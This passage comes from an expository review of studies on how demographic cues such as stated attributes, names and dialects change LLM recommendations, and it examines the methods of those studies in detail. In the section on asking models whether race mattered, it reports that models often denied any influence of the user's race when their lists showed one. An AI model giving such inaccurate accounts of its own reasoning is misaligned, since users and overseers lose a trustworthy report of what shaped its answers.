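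The Gemma results look simpler without the 1B model, because divergence rises from 4B to 12B in all three catalogues, most sharply for songs. Andre and colleagues suggest that the larger model may overemphasise attributes, for example by favouring French items more aggressively for a French user. This is plausible, and the film genres give it some support. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers ask what would happen above 70 billion parameters.

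Later work has done little to answer them. Sah, Lian and colleagues, in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, extended the method to Gemini 1.5 Flash with eight demographic attributes, but that model is older than Gemma 3. In an expanded version of their study, Das and Sakib chart the genres of 25 films that GPT-5.2 recommended for a woman and 25 for a man. They see a hint that women get more romantic films, but the two people also differ in age and occupation, so gender may not explain the difference. These results therefore describe mainly small or old models, and the best current ones may not behave the same way.

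### Action films

A divergence score measures how much a list changed, but not in what way. A change that steered a French student towards French universities could get the same score as one that steered a girl towards less selective universities. Andre and colleagues thought the stakes were highest for colleges, but they report only the scores for those lists, so readers can't tell what kind of change they found. For films, they also counted what was on the lists.

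Action films made up 40.5% of Gemma 3 4B's recommendations for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl", compared with 35.0% for the neutral user. When the researchers used "a male" and "a female" instead, the shares were 32.0% and 18.0%. They take this as strong evidence that the model reproduces gender stereotypes.

The evidence that the model recommends fewer action films to women is much better than the evidence that it recommends more to men. Both descriptions of a female user cut the number of action films by roughly half or more. The two descriptions of a male user have opposite effects: "a boy" gets one more action film than the neutral user, and "a male" gets slightly fewer. These two wordings differ by 8.5 percentage points, more than the 5.5 points between "a boy" and no description at all. The model's neutral list may already suit a stereotypical man, so that only "girl" and "female" require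 a change. "Boy" and "girl" also suggest a child, so these prompts vary age along with gender.

The larger model's lists were far more extreme. *Ethical AI Recommendations*, an account of the project on the website of Gauthier Roy, one of the researchers, reports that Gemma 3 12B gave "a boy" more than 60% action films and "a girl" none. Random variation is unlikely to produce a gap that large, which suggests that the 12B model's high divergence comes at least partly from the attributes themselves. A list of 20 highly rated films with no action films would be wrong for many girls.

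Five lists of 20 films contain 100 choices, so the average shares for 4B should be whole percentages, but two of them are 14.8% and 40.5%. Some lists may have had fewer than 20 films, or the researchers may have counted a different number of runs. The gap between girls and boys is too wide for this to matter much, but it could matter for the difference between the neutral user and "a boy", which is only about one film per list.

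### Western films

Andre and colleagues also used Gemma 3 12B to count Western films, which they defined as those from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

| User | Western share of the list |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 91.3% |
| "an American" | 94.0% |
| "a German" | 91.3% |
| "a Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "a Japanese" | 22.0% |
| "an Asian" | 45.3% |
| "an African" | 96.0% |
| "a Muslim" | 85.3% |
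| "a Buddhist" | 93.3% |

The researchers conclude that the model is biased towards Western content, especially when the prompt does not describe the user. They say that even the lists for non-Western users leaned towards Western films "compared to an unbiased distribution", but they do not define that distribution or report how many of the 500 films in the catalogue were Western.

The conclusion depends on how many of the 500 films were Western. If 450 were, a random list would be 90% Western, and the neutral user's 91.3% would show little or no preference. If 300 were, a random list would be 60% Western, and the model would be strongly favouring Western films. A catalogue of the highest-rated films on IMDb may well be closer to the first case. The high share of Western films would then reflect the preferences of the people who rated films on the site, not a preference added by the model.

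The differences between users are more informative, because every list came from the same catalogue. Stating that the user was Japanese cut the number of Western films from about 18 in 20 to between four and five. This is a strong association between nationality and the origin of films, whatever the catalogue contains. The count only separates Western films from all others, so the association may not be specific to Japanese films. Korean or Indian films would have had the same effect.

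The researchers call the result for "an African" anomalous and suggest quirks in the training data or a misinterpretation of the prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that the catalogue contained few African films. If it had only one or two, a model that chose them all would still have to fill the rest of the list with other films, so the test could miss even a strong association. "African" also covers many film industries, while "Japanese" refers to one that is well represented among highly rated films. The researchers published the catalogue, so anyone could count the African films among the 500 to see how many the model could have chosen.

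The religious labels had little effect, though they may not be comparable with nationalities. Most Buddhists live in Asia, but the model recommended almost the same share of Western films for "a Buddhist" as for an American. It may associate the word with American converts, or it may not use religion to decide which countries' films to recommend. These counts are consistent with both explanations.

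### Adding a stated taste

In their last test, Andre and colleagues added a preference to the prompt, telling Gemma 3 12B that the user was "an action movie fan", and again compared the film lists with and without an attribute. IOU divergence fell for most attributes, especially those for which it had been high, such as "a girl". The researchers conclude that the model prioritizes a relevant preference over weaker, stereotyped signals.

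Stating a taste probably does reduce the divergence between lists, since a girl who says she likes action films is unlikely to get a list with none. But divergence would fall somewhat even if the demographic attribute mattered as much as before, because the stated taste leaves fewer films to choose from. Two random selections of 20 from 500 films have 0.8 films in common on average. If both selections came from 100 action films, they would have four in common on average. If chance helped raise the highest-scoring attributes, their scores would also tend to fall furthest on a second measurement.

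The same effect may explain why the music lists of Zhang and colleagues changed so little when every user was a fan of a particular singer. A stated taste leaves the model fewer items to choose from, so it has fewer ways to treat groups differently. A researcher could allow for this by giving the girl and the boy a taste that still leaves hundreds of suitable films, or by checking which action films each receives.

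An attribute can still affect recommendations when the prompt states the user's tastes. In a master's thesis, Hamad tested several ways of describing users' tastes to a model and found that even minimal demographic information halved the overlap between lists after the prompts had corrected for the model's tendency to recommend popular items.

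## Separating the effect of an attribute from the effect of wording

When Andre and colleagues added "a girl" to a prompt, they gave the model new information about the user and also changed the prompt's wording. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. A changed list therefore doesn't show by itself that the attribute affected the model's answer.

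To separate the two effects, a researcher can add an irrelevant detail to the prompt, such as a house number, and see whether a demographic detail changes the answers more than that does. Or she can paraphrase the prompt without adding anything and use the resulting change in the answers as a baseline.

### How much rewording changes

In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked models to judge the toxicity or sentiment of texts, with and without a description of the person whose judgement they should predict. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the description changed up to 35% of one model's answers. Paraphrasing it without any description still changed 24% of that model's answers on the same texts, so the description can't be the only cause of the changes.

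Those models are old, but the review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models are still sensitive to phrasing. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a small Gemini 3.1 model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. It kept 84% to 89% of its original labels across three rewordings of its instructions.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable change in how often four recent models made one kind of choice after rewording 262 prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. But that overall rate can stay the same even when rewording changes individual answers, if equal numbers move in each direction. A divergence score counts every replaced title, so these changes add up instead of cancelling out.

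Repeating the same prompt underestimates this noise. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) finds that, in commercial recommenders that look up sources before they answer, paraphrasing a request changes the results more than repeating it does. This is partly because a small change in the request can alter which sources the system retrieves.

### A house number as a placebo

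Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, took the idea of an irrelevant cue from drug trials. Patients may improve after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so researchers compare a new drug with such a pill. Earlier studies of demographic prompting compared one group's description with another's, or with no description. A placebo cue has the same form as a cultural cue but should give the model no information about culture.

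The researchers used four kinds of cultural cue: a country, a personal name, a food and a word for a relative. Their placebos were a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. They chose 30 examples of each and put every example into five differently worded prompts. They combined each of these with 50 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, and gave the resulting 270,000 prompts to each of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Two datasets, on etiquette and on culturally dependent inferences, should have produced different answers for different cultures. The other two covered science and everyday morality, where the researchers expected culture to matter little.

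For each question, the researchers counted how many of the five wordings led to each answer, then calculated how much these counts varied across the 30 examples of a cue. If a model used cultural information sensibly, its counts would vary most when both the cue and the question were cultural, and little when either was neutral.

Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The other three models varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues, on both kinds of dataset. On the science questions, naming a country or a food changed as many as 15 of Llama's 50 answers. "India" changed seven, and "biryani", the food chosen to represent India, changed 14. Llama was also asked whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt mentioned someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama assessed the grammar of the sentence and answered that it was acceptable.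 When the language was Java, Llama treated the question as a moral one and answered that it was not.

These results show that a changed answer from one of the three less stable models is poor evidence of a cultural association. Those models may still have such associations, because cultural cues could push answers consistently in one direction and produce only as much variation as placebos that scatter answers at random.

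The control was also imperfect, because diseases and hobbies differ somewhat between regions, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that some supposedly neutral questions depended on culture. Placebos need particular care in a test of film recommendations. A house number is safer than a favourite planet, since a user whose favourite planet is Saturn might reasonably get more science fiction.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tried placebos on stronger models. GPT-4o and Claude rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails on a five-point scale. The placebo prompts gave a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoyed. Demographic descriptions changed the ratings by 0.16 to 0.25 points on average, depending on the model and the task, and some placebos changed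 them more.

Some demographic effects depended on the value of the attribute, whereas the placebo effect was much the same whichever colour or zodiac sign the prompt contained. For example, Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 points when the prompt specified an age of 18 to 24 and by 0.26 when it specified an age over 65. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic prompts have a systematic effect, although they ran each experiment only once and found most of the specific patterns in just one of the two models.

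Irrelevant details can also make answers worse. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which details such as names and favourite colours lowered performance on objective tasks by up to 30 percentage points.

### The format of the description

A researcher must also choose how to state the attribute. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found nine common formats in earlier work. These combine three ways of assigning a role ("You are...", "Think of..." or a short interview) with three ways of indicating the group (a name, a plain description or a form-like entry such as "a person of gender 'female'"). The team wrote two phrasings of each format, then had five open models produce self-descriptions and social media bios for people from 15 groups and answer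 survey questions for eight of those groups.

To look for stereotypes, Lutz and colleagues counted words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for white or male people, such as "resilience" for Black women. Switching between the two phrasings made no significant difference to how unevenly these words were spread across groups. Switching from "You are..." to an interview reduced the unevenness in all five models, as did using a name instead of a description. When told to think of, for example, "a Hispanic woman", Gemma 3 27B wrote about 70% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic people in languages other than English, but it wrote all of them in English when the same description came up in an interview.

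Testing only paraphrases of one sentence can therefore miss much of the variation due to how a prompt conveys an attribute. A film test that always uses "the user is a German" measures the effect of that sentence, and an interview that reveals the same nationality might produce a different list of films.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared the effect of a description with real differences between groups. They asked 23 open models to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, then compared the ratings with those of human annotators from each group. The table gives some results for the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

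| Task and group | Human annotators, relative to the average | Change when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, white | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, white | −0.001 | +0.051 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that describing the annotator shifts ratings in a direction that doesn't reliably depend on the group. The politeness results support this, because every race and gender description raised the ratings, even for groups that rated emails as less polite than average. Perhaps any line about the annotator would have raised them, and a placebo description could have tested this. The offensiveness results are more mixed. The researchers say ratings rose whichever group they named, but describing the annotator as white or as a man lowered them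 slightly, and the largest rise was for the group whose real ratings differed most.

Here too, the result depended on the format. In the main format, naming the group moved instruction-tuned models closer to some groups and further from others, but in an interview format it moved them further from all 16. Testing only one format would have led to the wrong conclusion about some of these groups.

### Paraphrases as a baseline

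In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for a paraphrase control. Such a control is needed because a researcher can't change an attribute without also changing the wording, so the measured effect always combines the two. They gave 919 medical cases to DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. The similar rates suggest that the model was mostly sensitive to any change in the text, although the gender result alone would have suggested that it was sensitive to gender.

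The paraphrase should change about as much text as the attribute does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of altered text from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice using paraphrases of matching size. Only five of 120 tests were significant, and none of those involved gender. Repeated runs of the same prompt would have been too lenient a baseline. Fourteen of 24 comparisons exceeded the variation between such runs, but 12 of the 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

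A test with a paraphrase control can still detect a real association. In another test, the models read biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female consistently made "professor" less likely, though the shift was too small to change many answers. Yang and colleagues also caution that a paraphrase may subtly change the meaning, which would make the control too strict, so finding no difference between changing the attribute and paraphrasing doesn't prove that the attribute has no effect.

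### One demographic sentence and three paraphrases

Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, applied a paraphrase control to recommendation lists. Their method, PromptShift, works as follows:

1. The history-only prompt shows the model 25 films or songs that a user liked and asks for 30 more.
2. The cued prompt is identical except for one added sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Other versions give the user's age group, or both gender and age group.
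3. Three further prompts leave out that sentence and paraphrase the instruction. One begins "Choose movies this viewer is likely to enjoy".
4. The researchers compare the first 20 titles on each list with the first 20 on the history-only list.

They used up to 600 users from each of MovieLens and Last.fm, and tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B.

Their first score, Drift, measures how far a list moved. Like the overlap measure it counts shared titles, but changes near the top weigh more. If X_d is the number of titles that two lists share in their first d places, then

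Drift = 1 − [ ((1 − p) / p) Σ (X_d / d) pᵈ + (X₂₀ / 20) p²⁰ ]

The sum runs from d = 1 to 20, and p is 0.9, so each place counts slightly less than the one before. Drift ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

The second score, SliceShift, measures whether the list moved towards the group's typical items. A "slice" is a group of users who share an attribute. For each film, Gan and Dong counted the women who had rated it at least four out of five and divided by the count for the women's most popular film. They did the same for all users, then subtracted that result from the women's. A positive difference means the film is relatively more popular among women than among all users. For groups of fewer than 30 people, they blended the group's figures with those for all users.

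Take four films and a female user:

| Film | Popularity among women | Popularity among all users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Suppose the history-only list is A and C, with an average difference of −0.05. If the model recommends A and B when the prompt also states her gender, the average rises to +0.05, so SliceShift is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. If it recommends A and D instead, SliceShift is zero. Drift is the same in both cases because only the second film changes.

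### How far the lists moved, and in which direction

| Data and model | Drift from paraphrases | Drift from demographic sentence | SliceShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.060 |
| Films, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.055 |
| Films, Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.058 |
| Songs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.068 |
| Songs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.061 |
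| Songs, Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.065 |

The demographic sentence changed the list more than the paraphrases did in all six settings, by 0.027 to 0.076 in Drift. But the paraphrases alone produced 87% to 96% as much Drift as the demographic sentence. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a researcher could easily have attributed the entire Drift of 0.571 in GPT-5.6 Terra's film lists to gender and age.

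Gan and Dong report no repeated runs of the same prompt and no significance tests, so some of the Drift in both columns may be random variation. The paraphrases rewrite the instruction, whereas the demographic sentence is added to an unchanged instruction. The demographic effect looks more convincing because it was larger even though the original wording stayed intact. But any added sentence about the user might change the list, so "The user's profile: house number is 14" would have been a closer control.

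SliceShift was positive in all six settings, ranging from 0.055 to 0.068. On a list of 20 films, a score of 0.06 is equivalent to replacing six films that each have a difference of −0.10 with six that each have +0.10. SliceShift is better evidence than Drift because random replacements should roughly cancel out over hundreds of users. Gan and Dong could have checked this with the lists they had, but they report no SliceShift for the paraphrases.

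The study's popularity calculation could also produce a positive score without any real difference in taste. Suppose 50% of all users like the most popular film overall, but only 40% of women like the women's most popular film. Another film that 30% of both groups like then scores 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 among women and 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 among all users. The difference is +0.15, although women like the film no more than users overall do. A list that only became more mainstream could therefore appear to become more female. If this explained the positive scores, average SliceShift should have fallen when the researchers moved generally popular items down the lists. Instead, it rose slightly, from 0.061 to 0.065.

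The prompts stated only users' real attributes. Giving the model the same history with the opposite gender would show more clearly whether the gender stated in the prompt changes the list.

### Reversing the shift

Gan and Dong also built a reranker, a program that reorders a list after the model has written it. It keeps the first five of the 30 titles in place and moves the others down if they are popular in the user's group. The adjustment is stronger for users whose own history is less typical of the group. The program then returns the top 20.

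Reranking cut average SliceShift by 62.42%, from 0.0612 to 0.0230. This reduction is less impressive because the reranker demotes titles using the same popularity table used to calculate the score. Average Drift fell only from 0.583 to 0.542, still slightly above the paraphrase average of 0.530. Reranking doesn't change the model, so the model still associates the group with the items.

The effect on recommendation quality was mixed. The share of lists with at least one title the user later liked rose from 84.2% to 88.5%. But NDCG, a score that is higher when such titles are nearer the top of the list, fell in four of the six settings, and its average fell from 0.496 to 0.487. It fell most for songs, by about 0.05 with both GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3-8B.

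A positive SliceShift shows the direction of a change, but the change may not be an error. If women who liked the same 25 films as a female user also tend to like the titles the cue brings in, her gender is useful information. If she is an exception, the cue makes her recommendations worse. The obvious test is to compare how many titles she later liked appear in the cued list and in the history-only list. Gan and Dong had the records to run this test, but they report accuracy only for cued lists before and after reranking.

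### Without a history

Every PromptShift prompt includes 25 items the user liked, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompts without a user history. Without those items, the model has less information about the user, and a demographic sentence might change the list much more. A paraphrase might too, so neither the Drift figures nor the gap between them can be assumed to hold for such prompts.

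Andre and colleagues did not include a paraphrase control for their history-free film lists. Because "a boy" and "a male" produced such different shares of action films, the small rise for "a boy" is unreliable evidence about gender. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the much wider gap between "a boy" and "a girl" in the larger Gemma model's lists.

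## Recommendations when a name, a dialect or a reference signals identity

The prompts in the previous studies state the user's nationality, but few people do this when they ask for dinner ideas. A chatbot is more likely to have the user's name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite an OpenAI analysis in which names were the most common single memory stored about users. They tested whether a first name alone changes a model's suggestions.

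### Nine hundred first names

Pawar and colleagues took 30 popular first names, half male and half female, from each of 30 countries in a dataset of Facebook users, and treated each country as one culture. They wrote more than 80 questions about food and drink, traditions and rituals, and clothing, such as "What kind of soups can I try?" They put each name in the system prompt, the background text that a model receives before the user's question, in the form "My name is Daisuke". Four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, each generated about 90,000 answers. The researchers ran a smaller version of the test on GPT-4o mini.

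A larger Llama model then judged every answer against all 30 countries. If the first suggestion named a country, the answer counted as favouring only that country. If the first suggestion was generic, the answer counted as favouring a country only if later suggestions mentioned that country repeatedly. So a list of festivals that starts with Holi and continues with the Japanese festival of Obon doesn't count as favouring Japan.

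The score for a country is the share of answers that favour it when the user has a name from that country, minus the share that favour it when the prompt gives no name. Suppose 45 of 100 answers to users with Korean names favour Korea, and 5 of 100 do when no name is given. The score is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. As in the film tests, subtracting the baseline removes the models' general preferences, which here favour Japanese and Indian items.

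Scores can also be negative. If three of 100 answers favour Ireland when the prompt has no name, and only one of 100 does when it has an Irish name, the score is −0.02. A share can't fall below zero, so a country that the model rarely mentions when there is no name can only have a slightly negative score, while a positive score can approach 1.

### Which names changed the answers

Korean and Russian names had the strongest effects in Llama, with scores of about 0.4 to 0.5. Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names had negative scores, particularly in Llama and Aya, another open model. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models have not learned strong links between these names and their cultures.

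The names may be part of the reason. The popular Irish names include Mark, James and Paul, which are also common elsewhere. Answers to users called James favoured the United States 12% of the time and Ireland 3%. More distinctive names drew more answers favouring Ireland, with 21 for Sinead and 17 for Aoife. But Daisuke had 133 answers favouring Japan, so recognisable names can't explain the whole difference between countries. A country's score reflects both how distinctive its popular names are and what the model associates with the country.

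Every prompt with a name has the same form, which partly controls for wording. Names from other countries reduced the share of Japanese, Chinese and Indian suggestions, while Japanese and Indian names produced some of the highest scores for their own countries. Adding a sentence about a name can't by itself explain effects in opposite directions.

When the prompt included a name, the average share of answers favouring a country rose from 0.071 to 0.121 for clothing questions and from 0.061 to 0.098 for questions about traditions and rituals. Pawar and colleagues think clothing is more sensitive because it carries obvious cultural markers, but the wording of the questions could also explain it. Nine of the 14 clothing questions contain "tradition" or "traditional", compared with two of the 38 about food and drink. The researchers found that "tradition" contributed disproportionately to the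 answers favouring a country when the prompt included a name, and very little when it didn't.

Someone who asks which traditional outfit to wear to a wedding must have some tradition in mind, and the name is the only clue to which one. If the user is called Ji-woo, a Korean outfit is a reasonable guess. Suggesting Korean soup when Ji-woo asks only for soup is better evidence that the model associates the name with Korean items regardless of the request.

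### How far to trust the judge

Two PhD students labelled 300 answers together, and the judge agreed with them 95% of the time. That agreement is less reassuring if most of the correct labels were "no". When no name was given, the average share of answers favouring a country ranged from 3.5% to 7.1% across the four open models. A judge that labelled every such answer "no" would be right about 93% to 97% of the time. The researchers don't report how many of the 300 answers favoured the country in question.

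The name may also have affected the judge's assessments. Its instructions include checking the greeting for cultural references, and one of their examples is an answer that greets "Hiroyuki Shimizu". An answer to a prompt without a name has no such greeting, so part of the measured increase could come from how the judge treats the greeting rather than from the suggestions. Removing names from the answers before judging them would have prevented this.

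Pawar and colleagues also tried having a model check whether each answer contained a fact from a database of statements about cultures, such as that Indian cooks use tamarind in many ways. This method agreed with the students 85.4% of the time. It tended to overestimate bias, because a list of dishes from around the world matches facts about several countries.

Across countries, the scores from the two methods had a Pearson correlation of only 0.218 (1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none). The correlation between the countries' ranks was 0.423. Agreement was much higher, at 0.782, among countries that either method placed in its top ten, so the findings for the most strongly affected countries are more reliable than any ranking of the rest. For food, the correlation among the top countries was 1.000, which is surprising for two imperfect methods and may be based on very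 few values.

### Dialects, references and plain statements

Kantharuban and colleagues used official population data, so they did not need a judge. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to recommend five American universities to a high-school student, or five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago to a recent graduate. The prompts also varied details such as test scores and budgets, so that race would not be the only information about the user. Each model answered 8,600 prompts for each task.

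The researchers signalled that a user was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian in three ways:

- Dialect changed the grammar or wording, as in "I be in school".
- References mentioned a sport, club, job, hobby or place that people associate with the group.
- Explicit statements took the form "Keep in mind that I am Black".

The score for a Black user's list was the average Black share of the population across the five recommended places. A list with four universities that are 5% Black and one that is 80% Black scores 20%, the same as a list of five that are each 20% Black. The average therefore doesn't show whether the model added one historically Black university to an otherwise ordinary list or changed every recommendation.

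The table shows GPT-4o's results for neighbourhoods. Each figure is the average share of residents who belong to the user's own group.

| User | No cue | Dialect | Reference | Explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2% | 38.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Black | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 15.2% |

Explicit statements usually had the largest effect, followed by references, while dialect made little or no difference. For example, GPT-4o's university recommendations for Black users had Black shares of 9.4% without a cue, 9.5% with dialect, 14.0% with a reference and 27.6% with a statement. There were a few exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's neighbourhood recommendations for Asian users, where references had a slightly larger effect than statements.

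The university figures are safer for comparing prompts than for describing student bodies. When the prompt has no cue, GPT-4o's four shares add up to about 104%, so the categories must overlap, perhaps because the data count Hispanic people of any race.

The references were also unusually strong cues, more telling than most people's hobbies. The researchers asked each model which things were "most uniquely and stereotypically associated" with a group, removed unsuitable answers, and put the rest into the prompts. Some neighbourhood prompts also said the user wanted to live near a particular amenity. If that amenity is more common in Black neighbourhoods, a model could recommend those neighbourhoods just because the user asked for it. This may be why references sometimes affected neighbourhood recommendations much more than university recommendations. In Gemini's lists for Black users, references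 raised the Black share from 11.3% to 30.8% for neighbourhoods, but only from 8.7% to 13.1% for universities.

### Narrow lists and a familiar default

When users stated their race, the models recommended a narrow range of neighbourhoods. Kantharuban and colleagues measured diversity as entropy divided by its maximum, so a score of 1 means the model recommends every neighbourhood equally often. GPT-4o's recommendations to Black users scored 0.49, while the actual distribution of Black residents scored 0.77. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.11, and the neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users were home to 7.8% of the cities' Black population, compared with over 50% for Gemini.

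White users also got narrow lists, with a diversity of 0.55 from GPT-4o compared with 0.87 in reality. The study gives no diversity scores for prompts without a race, so the narrowness may come from the models' tendency to recommend the same well-known places to everyone, which the researchers noticed when prompts contained no other details. Stating a race may narrow the lists further, but these scores don't show by how much.

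Prompts with no cue gave results close to those for White users. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were 39.2% White on average, whether the user said they were White or didn't mention race. Unlike White users, Black and Hispanic users have to mention their race to get recommendations that reflect it.

The researchers also looked for stereotypes in the explanations for the recommendations. When only the dialect varied, the words most typical of each group's neighbourhood explanations included "bus-accessible" for Black users and "car-accessible" for Asian users. In university explanations, "agricultural" was typical for users who said they were Black. The researchers interpret this as an assumption about what Black students want, but "Greensboro" is on the same list, and North Carolina Agricultural and Technical State University is a historically Black university in Greensboro. "Agricultural"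 may therefore describe a university that the model recommended.

### Asking the model whether race mattered

After each list, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model in the same conversation, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When non-White users had stated their race, the answer was usually yes, although less consistently for Asian users. When race was only implied, the answer was yes at most 7.7% of the time. White users almost never received a yes.

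Many of the denials were wrong. When GPT-4o's answer to Black users was that race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it recommended were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% without any cue. When its answer was that race had mattered, the figure was 35.6%. The researchers report significant bias in every model despite the denials, though the effect was sometimes negligible. In GPT-4o mini's university lists for Black users, the Black share was 11.18% with a denial and 11.17% without a cue.

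An average can't show which individual denials were wrong. If the cue raised the Black share by 17 points in one list out of five and left the other four unchanged, the average would rise by 3.4 points, as it did for GPT-4o. Four of the five denials would then be correct. The question is also somewhat ambiguous when the user has only mentioned a hobby, because the hobby may have affected the list without the model first inferring the user's race.

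The wrong denials don't have to be deliberate. The model generates its reply from the conversation, which shows that the user said "I am Black" and that the list includes Harlem, but not what the model would have recommended otherwise. A user who wants to know can repeat the request in a new conversation without the cue.

Models' explanations can also leave out the gender and ethnicity of the people they recommend. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, a 2026 audit, examined 21,143 reasons that models gave for choosing a doctor. At most 0.03% mentioned the doctor's gender, and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity. Yet gender accounted for about 3.0% of the total weight the models gave to the doctors' attributes in their choices, and ethnicity for about 3.5%.

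### When tailoring helps

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't use someone's race to guess preferences they haven't expressed, especially for decisions about where to study or live. American cities have a long history of confining minorities to particular areas, and a model that recommends Black neighbourhoods to Black graduates could reinforce that segregation. The guess may also be wrong, and a user who doesn't know that a passing remark changed the recommendations can't correct the mistake.

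They also accept that ignoring identity can harm users. A Black student may want to attend a historically Black university, and a model that never recommends one serves that student worse than it serves a student whose preferences match its defaults. They want models to use identity when the user wants them to, make neutral assumptions otherwise, and always be open about it. But neutral assumptions are difficult to make, because in their results the lists without a cue were closest to those for White users. Removing the cue removes a possible stereotype, but it doesn't make the list suit everyone equally.

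The disagreement is therefore mostly about how a model should tell what the user wants. Pawar and colleagues would have models disclose their assumptions so that users can correct them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected people's preferences among versions of an answer that used stored information differently, then trained a model to predict those preferences. This method could show when people welcome a recommendation based on their background, though following the majority's preference may not protect those who dislike it.

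### Newer models

The models in both main studies are old, and the evidence on recent ones is less direct. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to choose five apartments from 120 listings in New York. Some requests included a name that Americans tend to perceive as White or Black. No name comparison was significant after correction for the number of tests. In GPT-5.6 Luna's main results, the typical recommended listing was in an area that was 4.7% Black when the request included either kind of name and 4.2% Black when it included no name.

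This is good evidence that a name had little effect in that task, but the task limited how large an effect could be. Every renter had a fixed budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute, and only 40 of the 120 listings met these requirements. Lo also warns that the result doesn't cover open-ended requests, in which a model decides where to look.

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, made open-ended requests to seven models for zip codes in four American cities. Their prompts stated the user's race explicitly, and they tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models recommended areas with more residents of the user's race, but the pattern depended on the model and the city. In Houston, models steered Hispanic users away from Hispanic areas.

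Adding lifestyle preferences usually increased the number of models that steered users by race. Stating a love of action films had the opposite effect in Andre and colleagues' test, perhaps because it names a kind of film, whereas a wish for a good community leaves the model to infer what that means for the user. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude mainly recommended the South Side to Black users with families and the North Side to other users with the same wishes.

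The two housing studies differ in their models, cues and choice of places, so they don't show whether newer models have improved. A better test would be to give Lo's models the open-ended request, using Lo's names.

Real conversations may also contain weaker cues than researchers' prompts. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed questions about salaries, benefits and other matters after real conversations from two datasets. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average, while individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Asked to guess seven user attributes, Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, did better on only two than it would have by always guessing the most common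 answer.

These were yes-or-no questions and salary figures rather than recommendation lists, and a small model may still respond strongly to a rare, obvious cue. But the results make it unlikely that ordinary conversations have effects as large as those of the carefully chosen references in Kantharuban and colleagues' prompts. The title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also suggests that names, dialects and explicit statements may not be interchangeable.

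### Assistants that remember the user

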